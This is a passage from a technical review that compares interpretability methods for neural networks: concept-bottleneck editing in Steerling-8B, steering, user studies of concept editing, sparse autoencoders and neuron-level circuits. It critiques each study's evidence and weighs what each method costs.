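Many of those changes may have had nothing to do with the concepts. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers by picking words at random according to their probabilities, so the answers could change even without an edit, and their list of conditions doesn't include an unedited rerun. Another part of the study gives a rough idea of how unstable the answers were. The model caught 59 of the 132 hazards when the case descriptions presented the patients as white, 64 when they presented them as Black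 and 49 when they presented them as Hispanic. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but these counts differ by more than the net effect of any edit in the table.

The scoring adds more noise. A response counted as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider", but "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. An edit that changed only a response's wording could therefore seem to correct or break it. The phrases are also a poor test for the 21 physician-written privacy hazards, since a good response to those need not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

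The model was not well suited to the task either. The study depended on the model following an instruction, but Guide Labs described the version in its software package as a base model, meaning one not trained to follow instructions.

Only 8% of Steerling's concepts are medical, although the study describes all of them that way. This doesn't change the counts, but it affects how to interpret them. Most of the random concepts probably had nothing to do with medicine, and editing them worked no worse. A library built for triage might do better. The researchers also selected concepts by their statistics rather than their names, so the study doesn't test whether a doctor who read the names could choose more useful ones.

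According to the study, the failure occurred because the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation. Its evidence is that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But Steerling allows at most 32 known concepts to be active on a token, which leaves 99.91% inactive by design. The residual may be a better explanation because, as described earlier, an edit to a concept cancels out if the model then recalculates the residual. The study gives a formula for the edited sum of concepts but doesn't report what happened to the residual. If the software recalculated it, no choice of concepts could have helped.

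The study is decent evidence that this way of editing did not repair this model's triage, but much weaker evidence that built-in concepts cannot help people correct a model.

Basu and colleagues also tested post-hoc methods on a conventional model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on only 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so the features were not very sparse. Changing the 20 features most associated with hazards did not correct any of the model's errors or introduce new ones, and neither did changing random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but an edit that never reached the output would give the same result. Because the autoencoder had so little training data, the test is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

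Their most successful edit used an unnamed direction, which they computed by subtracting the model's average activations on missed hazards from those on caught ones. They added this direction while the model wrote its answer. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of 65 correct detections. They did not finish the control test with a random direction at that strength. At half the strength, a random direction corrected 3 missed hazards and broke 9 correct detections, so the choice of direction probably mattered.

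They also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations, which separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They conclude that the activations contain far more information about hazards than the model's answers reveal. However, physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that only recognised the style of writing would label 80% of the cases correctly. Theirs labelled 96% correctly, so it probably did detect something more, but the mix of cases exaggerates how much information about hazards the activations contain.

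### The developers' steering results

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable control has to be designed into a model, because methods applied after training may look for concepts that the model never had. When Guide Labs released Steerling, it said that controlling concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples.

Madsen and colleagues later described a steering method that adds a concept's vector to the hidden state at every blank position, from a chosen layer onwards, whereas the clinical study overwrote the concept's activation. The remaining layers can then use the added vector. Recalculating the residual does not cancel this edit, because the hidden state itself has changed.

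Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated each passage from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The harmonic mean of the two average ratings is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
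| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly makes the model write about the chosen concept, and more strongly than a prompt does, but the text reads worse. On the combined score, describing the concept in the earlier model's prompt does about as well as steering the later model. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the later model, so these results don't show that steering is better than prompting.

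About a third of the concepts never became active in the pretrained model, however strongly the researchers steered it. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such edits in training, so they added four short phases in which they injected a concept's vector and trained the model to activate that concept and produce its typical words. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised the harmonic mean of the concept and quality scores from 1.088 to 1.189. Most of the gain came from quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose from 1.208 to 1.244.

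These results are compatible with the clinical study, because writing about emergencies is different from recognising them. Steering a model towards "medical emergency" on every message might catch some missed hazards, but it would probably also flag harmless messages. A useful correction has to change wrong answers without changing right ones, and the steering test doesn't measure whether steering does either.

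*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a procedure closer to correction, in which developers find the concepts that contributed to a harmful output and then suppress them. Its example is a prompt that leads the model to give instructions for explosive devices. To judge whether suppression repairs the model, people would need to know how many harmful outputs it prevents, how many harmless answers about mining or chemistry it damages, and whether suppressing random concepts works equally well. Suppression as Madsen and colleagues describe it also lowers the scores of the words that the concept promotes, so it works partly as a word filter, and the model may be able to express the same idea in other words.

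### Edits by people who know the answer

Concept edits have worked much better in image classifiers when the editor had the true labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising every concept labeled as present corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and changed only 2.7% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. On photographs of birds, the same kind of edit corrected 61% of errors and changed 9.9% of correct answers.

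*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers whose only input is a written caption of each image. Adding one concept typical of the right class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the 20 classes that the models misclassified most often.

These tests are good evidence that the answers depend on the concepts. But the first edit requires someone who can correctly identify the concepts in the image, and the second requires someone who already knows the right class and so doesn't need the classifier. Neither test measures how well people do when they are unsure and would want help.

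### User studies

Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person saw ten cases, and the model was right on eight of them. One group worked unaided, a second saw the model's answer, and a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could change the concepts and watch the model's answer update.

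| Accuracy | Unaided | Model's answer | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The differences of 2 to 4 points may be real but too small for the studies to detect.

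The concepts did help people with some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts but could not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The difference is a debugging utility of 0.13, which is only just significant (p = 0.047). The sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others were more likely to edit a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Participants left most of the model's mistakes about concepts uncorrected, even though they had only six concepts to check.

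Editing had no significant effect on accuracy for emails. For sparrows, people were right in 88% of the cases where they edited something and 79% of the others, but they chose when to edit and may have done so when the picture was clear. When Bogani and colleagues left out everyone who never edited, the remaining people were right 86% of the time, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049).

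This comparison removes the less engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. The email result supports their reply a little, but effort may matter more when people are learning to recognise unfamiliar birds, so the evidence that editing itself helped is weak.

An earlier pair of studies had less encouraging results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. The model was right on seven of the ten. Seven of the doctors edited concepts, but only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.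 With so few doctors, the study could have missed a fairly large effect, and it had no comparison group that worked without concepts.

In the second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play compared with seeing only the advice (p = 0.042), but editing the concepts did not significantly improve their play. People agreed with the model on 87% of moves when they edited concepts, compared with 77% otherwise. Furby and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the model, and think some of that trust was misplaced.

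The doctors' edits often made the concepts more accurate but not the diagnosis. In blackjack, edits to the less accurate model tended to improve its advice or leave it equally good, while edits to the more accurate model made its advice worse.

Neither pair of studies measured explanation utility directly, because participants had to solve the task rather than predict the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which concepts helped people predict a model's outputs, but note that most of those studies did not measure whether people and the model together made better decisions.

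### Why a readable, causal component may not help

Imagine a model that sends patients to hospital when this score is above zero:

$$2\times\text{chest pain}+1\times\text{breathlessness}-3\times\text{young adult}$$

A 25-year-old with chest pain gets a score of 2 − 3 = −1, so the model sends her home, although she has a blood clot in her lung. The chest-pain concept is easy to understand, and removing it lowers the score by exactly 2, as the explanation predicts. But its activation is already correct, so someone who only corrects wrong activations has nothing to change. Raising it from 1 to 2 would give a score of 1 and send her to hospital, but the same edit would also send in every young adult with chest pain from a pulled muscle.

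The mistake comes from the weight on age, or from a missing concept that would distinguish a clot from a pulled muscle. Correcting activations can fix a mistake only if the model detected some concept wrongly and the rest of the model uses the corrected value properly. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model in their studies often didn't use corrected values properly because it weighted concepts differently than people would.

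People also have to find the right concept. *Measuring What Matters* points out that the value of an edit depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to look at. This is manageable with six concepts, but 33,732 require a method for choosing among them. The concepts chosen by the clinical study's method were almost equally active whether the model was right or wrong.

Before recruiting participants, builders can estimate how many errors people could fix by editing concepts. They can replace every predicted concept with its true value and count the errors that remain, which no correction to the concepts could fix. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, 59% of the ImageNet errors remained after edits based on the true labels, although those edits only raised the concepts that were present and did not lower the others.

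## Comparison with ordinary training followed by analysis

Most developers train a network for performance alone, and analysts then look for components that people can understand. This later analysis works on existing models and cannot make them perform worse. The main risk is that analysts find components the network does not use.

Gao and colleagues call a component built-in if it lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder is not built-in, because the network runs without it. The network's own neurons are built-in, although nobody designed them to be readable. Much of the recent debate is about whether analysts need sparse autoencoders or can read the neurons directly.

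### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $x$ at one point in a finished network and rebuilds them from a few atoms:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder, made up of $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and the function $f$, sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts explains that the aim is to give features stored in overlapping directions separate entries in $z$. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

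In Kim and colleagues' dictionary network, the output is a weighted sum of atoms. In Bai and Ma's language model, the next layer receives only such a sum. A sparse autoencoder approximates an ordinary network's activation $x$ with a weighted sum of atoms $\hat x$, but the next layer still receives $x$, including the error $x - \hat x$ that no atom describes.

Analysts can pass the reconstruction $\hat x$ to the next layer in place of $x$, but then they are studying a different and worse network. If they add the error back, they restore the original network but let an undescribed quantity affect the output. Arora and colleagues include this error as a separate node when they look for circuits among atoms. The residual in Steerling-8B works the same way, so a sparse autoencoder with its error added back gives as exact a sum as Steerling does. Steerling differs in that its training used residual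 dropout, which encouraged the model to use its concepts.

An error that looks small can greatly reduce a model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations $x$ at a single layer with the autoencoder's copy $\hat x$ usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the activations at one layer are set to zero and to 2.2 when the copy replaces them. The copy recovers 98% of the loss. But if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the model with the copy performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Leo Gao agreed in a reply that measuring loss recovery against zeroed activations gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda added that it is hard to find the right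 curve for converting loss into compute. The estimate is two years old and rests on extrapolation, so it is better evidence about how to report the error than about its size today.

A dictionary may have the wrong atoms even if its reconstruction error is small. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on a plane exactly, with at most two active at a time. They would therefore rebuild the hidden activations of the pentagon network exactly, but that network stores five features, so at least one would have no atom of its own. A penalty on total activation would help, because the correct dictionary needs only one atom for each feature.

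*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders and related tools can have many solutions with no error, some of which recover none of the true features. The proofs use an approximation that holds when features rarely occur together.

Training can also get stuck. In one of their examples, a single atom responds to two unrelated features and rebuilds each as the average of both, while a second atom never activates. Adjusting the encoder alone or the atoms alone cannot reduce the error. They suggest fixing some atoms to known directions, which improved recovery of the true features in their tests. This brings post-hoc analysis closer to choosing components in advance, and it requires knowing some of the features already.

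### Trained dictionaries and random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of a sparse autoencoder's success depends on learning the right atoms. Dictionaries whose atoms had to stay near their random starting directions got description scores almost as high as those of fully trained ones. The researchers also fixed the atoms completely, or fixed the encoder's directions, and ran two tests of usefulness.

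The first, sparse probing, looks for the single atom that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. The second tests whether analysts can edit one fact without disturbing others. To change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan", they copy some of the atoms' activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should still output French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

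The nearly random dictionaries scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. The other results show a larger difference between the baselines:

| | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random | Atoms fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The two rows come from different designs of sparse autoencoder, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

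The successful baseline is not completely random, which gives defenders of sparse autoencoders a good reply to the claim that random dictionaries do as well as trained ones. An atom that must keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Training can therefore move every atom a long way towards a useful feature. When the atoms cannot move at all, both scores in the table are clearly lower.

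The objection to the probing test still stands despite this reply. With 225 atoms active, a dictionary of completely random atoms scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. The test picks the best of 73,728 atoms, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match a concept by chance.

They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. Their experiments on artificial data support this distinction. When all 3,200 true features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only 3 features. Post-hoc dictionaries can therefore find the right features under favourable conditions, but the usual tests do not reliably show when they have. A built-in dictionary needs the same controls, because the network can compute with an atom that isn't meaningful.

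### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Neurons avoid the problem of reconstruction error because the output of a feedforward block is exactly the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by a fixed vector. Researchers had mostly stopped using neurons for this purpose because neurons seemed too polysemantic and circuits built from them were too large.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that the size of the circuits was largely due to the method. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". They measured the difference $m$ between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, and then scored each neuron's contribution:

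$$\text{attribution}=(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and the slope estimates how much $m$ changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.5, its attribution is 1. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions.

Earlier work had treated each number in a feedforward block's output as a neuron, although each mixes contributions from many neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations made these circuits about 100 times smaller. Calculating the slope more accurately then closed the remaining size gap between them and circuits built from sparse autoencoders.

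About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's feedforward blocks were enough for nearly perfect results. The researchers fixed all other neurons at their averages and checked that $m$ stayed close to its original value. They then fixed only the circuit's neurons and checked that $m$ fell almost to where it would be with every neuron fixed. The second check matters because a search can produce a circuit that works but that the complete network does not use, as happened with some of the pruned circuits described earlier. The researchers also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state in questions about state capitals, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

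The evidence is strong for these tasks, but the tasks are simple, and the grammar prompts follow fixed templates. The circuits leave the attention blocks running normally, so a reader can see which neurons carry the information that the subject is plural, but not how attention moved that information to the verb.

### How readable the neurons are

A small circuit helps only if people can understand its neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for another has two poles with one job each. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

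In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the definition of a neuron's job has also changed. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this expansion to related patterns recursive generalisation, and distinguishes it from an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

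The distinction matters for theories of how networks learn, but it is less useful to someone inspecting a network. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata says the 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. It roughly indicates how often neurons make sense in hindsight, but it does not mean that people can predict what 90% of them respond to.

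Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, could predict which text activates them. Each feedforward block in such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the descriptions. Using these, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy for many neurons. For example, if a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, random text will rarely contain one.

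In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the method could have repaired at best. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. These tests are much better than asking whether a neuron's top examples look coherent, but they mostly cover strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

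To show that the model depends mostly on strong activations, the researchers kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, inneratom-ai pointed out that this count leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

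The router may also make neurons seem more specialised than they are. If it sends one expert mostly computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that sorting tokens into groups without the router made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends less on the token itself.

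In November, Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to reading neurons. The first is that each layer might represent the same concept differently. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts. Someone checking which neurons a fact depends on therefore has many to read, but they usually make sense together.

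*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have a clear job, because a list of those jobs does not explain how the neurons work together. In inneratom-ai's test, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read the computation behind a single token.

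It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the most capable models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot check this in models whose architecture is secret, but that some of the work probably transfers.

### What built-in structure would still add

If these results hold, there is much less reason to use designs that only aim to make neurons readable. Softmax linear units made at most about 60% of neurons readable. Cammarata's figure of 90% for ordinary neurons comes from a different test, so the two figures do not show that ordinary models now do better. Researchers could find out by applying the new tools to models with and without softmax linear units.

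The evidence from image models partly supports designing networks to be interpretable. As described earlier, ordinary architectural improvements made nearly all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. Their inventors wanted better learning, but the result shows that architecture can determine whether people can read a network. Builders could choose the most readable of several equally accurate architectures.

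Even if every neuron in a dense network has a clear function, the network's connections can still include many interference weights. Single weights were easier to explain in sparse models, although most of them went unexplained there too. Weights also stay the same for every input, whereas Arora and colleagues' circuits can change with the input. For predicting how a network will combine its features in a new situation, sparse weights are therefore the best remaining argument for building in structure.

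Named concepts are useful when people know in advance what they need to inspect. For example, a hospital may require a component for chest pain, which ordinary training may not produce. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched for neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons usually detected it better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

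Analysts can train such a classifier on an ordinary network's activations for any concept they have labels for, which takes much less computation than training a new model. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, the classifier shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A strict concept bottleneck forces the prediction to depend on the concepts. Steerling has this advantage only to the extent that its output comes from its named concepts.

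### What Steerling-8B's concepts cost

Gao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses when it is forced to use human concepts. Madsen and colleagues set out to measure this loss with four families of language models. Two families wrote text one token at a time, and two filled in blanks, as Steerling does. Only one family of each kind had a concept module.

For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and adjusted the amount of text to keep the total compute the same. The best size at each budget shows how builders should divide compute between parameters and text. The budgets covered a thousandfold range. Researchers usually describe the results with a formula such as

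$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other values come from fitting the data.

Madsen and colleagues found that the concept module shifted the exponents for the best use of compute by a small, fixed amount, and they conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. The exponents alone don't establish this, because they describe how to divide compute, not how much worse the model becomes. Even a fixed shift in an exponent has an effect that grows with compute. If the best model size grows as $C^{0.50}$ without concepts and $C^{0.52}$ with them, where $C$ is compute, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the ratio of the second size to the first by about 15% ($1000^{0.02} \approx 1.15$). More direct evidence would come from measuring the difference in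 loss between matched models at the same compute, and whether that difference grows as compute increases.

The fitted exponents may depend on whether $N$ includes the concept module, because the module's list of concepts stays the same length while the transformer grows. Steerling's 33,732 known concepts have vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 138 million parameters in total, which is less than 2% of the model. In a small model with vectors of 256 numbers, the same concepts would need 8.6 million parameters, almost as many as a complete 10-million-parameter model has.

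At 8 billion parameters, the complete module, including the unknown concepts, accounts for 4% of the total. Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. That assumes the number of concepts stays the same, but a more capable model may need more concepts to describe what it has learned.

The fits from small models predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it is too imprecise to detect a small increase in loss from the concept module. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.2, as assumed earlier, an error of 0.11 corresponds to a factor of about 3.5 in compute. The prediction therefore can't be used to tell whether the concept module increases the compute needed to reach a given loss by that factor or not at all.

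Comparing Steerling with a version that had the same data and training but no concepts would show how much the concepts lower performance. Madsen and colleagues' main comparison at this size is instead with open models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs, which is good evidence that a model with built-in concepts can be useful. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. The other models' extra compute might explain the whole gap, or Steerling's data might make up for part of the loss caused by the concepts.

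The interpretability measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better, had concept vectors that matched their names more closely, and had higher coverage. In Steerling, three of the four measures were close to their predicted values.

Some of this improvement might have happened without the concept module. Larger models understand text better, so a classifier trained on an ordinary model's activations would probably also predict the labels more accurately as the model grew. Researchers could easily check this by training classifiers for the same concepts on the matched models without concept modules and comparing the trends. If the trends were the same, the improvement would come from scale, not from building the concepts in.

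The concept module adds little computation to training, about 4% of the total. Steerling trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which takes roughly $6.5\times10^{22}$ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The concept module's share would be about $2.6\times10^{21}$. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. Even at the processor's top speed, this is at most $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations, so the concept module would have used as much computation as training nearly 200 such autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders for a larger model would take more computation, but post-hoc analysis would probably still take less than the concept module. These figures leave out the labelling that Steerling required before training.

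### The routes compared

| Route | What people can read | What this covers | Cost in training or performance | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary as the network | Image fragments | The rebuilt image, with unreported error | A solver runs for every image | 128 atoms, 1,000 charts |
| Sparse coding inside a language model | Neurons, though descriptions predict little | Feedforward blocks, but not attention | Higher loss than GPT-2 at the same depth | 81 million parameters |
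| Softmax linear units | About 60% of neurons, or 42% in the 64-layer model | Strong activations only | Equivalent to changing model size by up to 5% | 50 billion parameters |
| Sparse CLIP | Features in the last layer | The output, but not how earlier layers compute it | 14% more parameters in the image network | 55,296 features |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits and some single weights | A few simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
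| Steerling-8B | 33,732 named concepts | 88–89% of the logit, including unnamed concepts | 4% of parameters, plus labels; effect on performance unclear | 8 billion parameters |
| Sparse autoencoders after training | Atoms with written descriptions | One layer's activations, minus the error | No change to the model; about 12 processor-hours per dictionary for a small model | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet |
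| Ordinary neurons | Roughly 90% of neuron poles, by Cammarata's estimate | Feedforward blocks, but not attention | No extra training; agents write the descriptions | Trillions of parameters |
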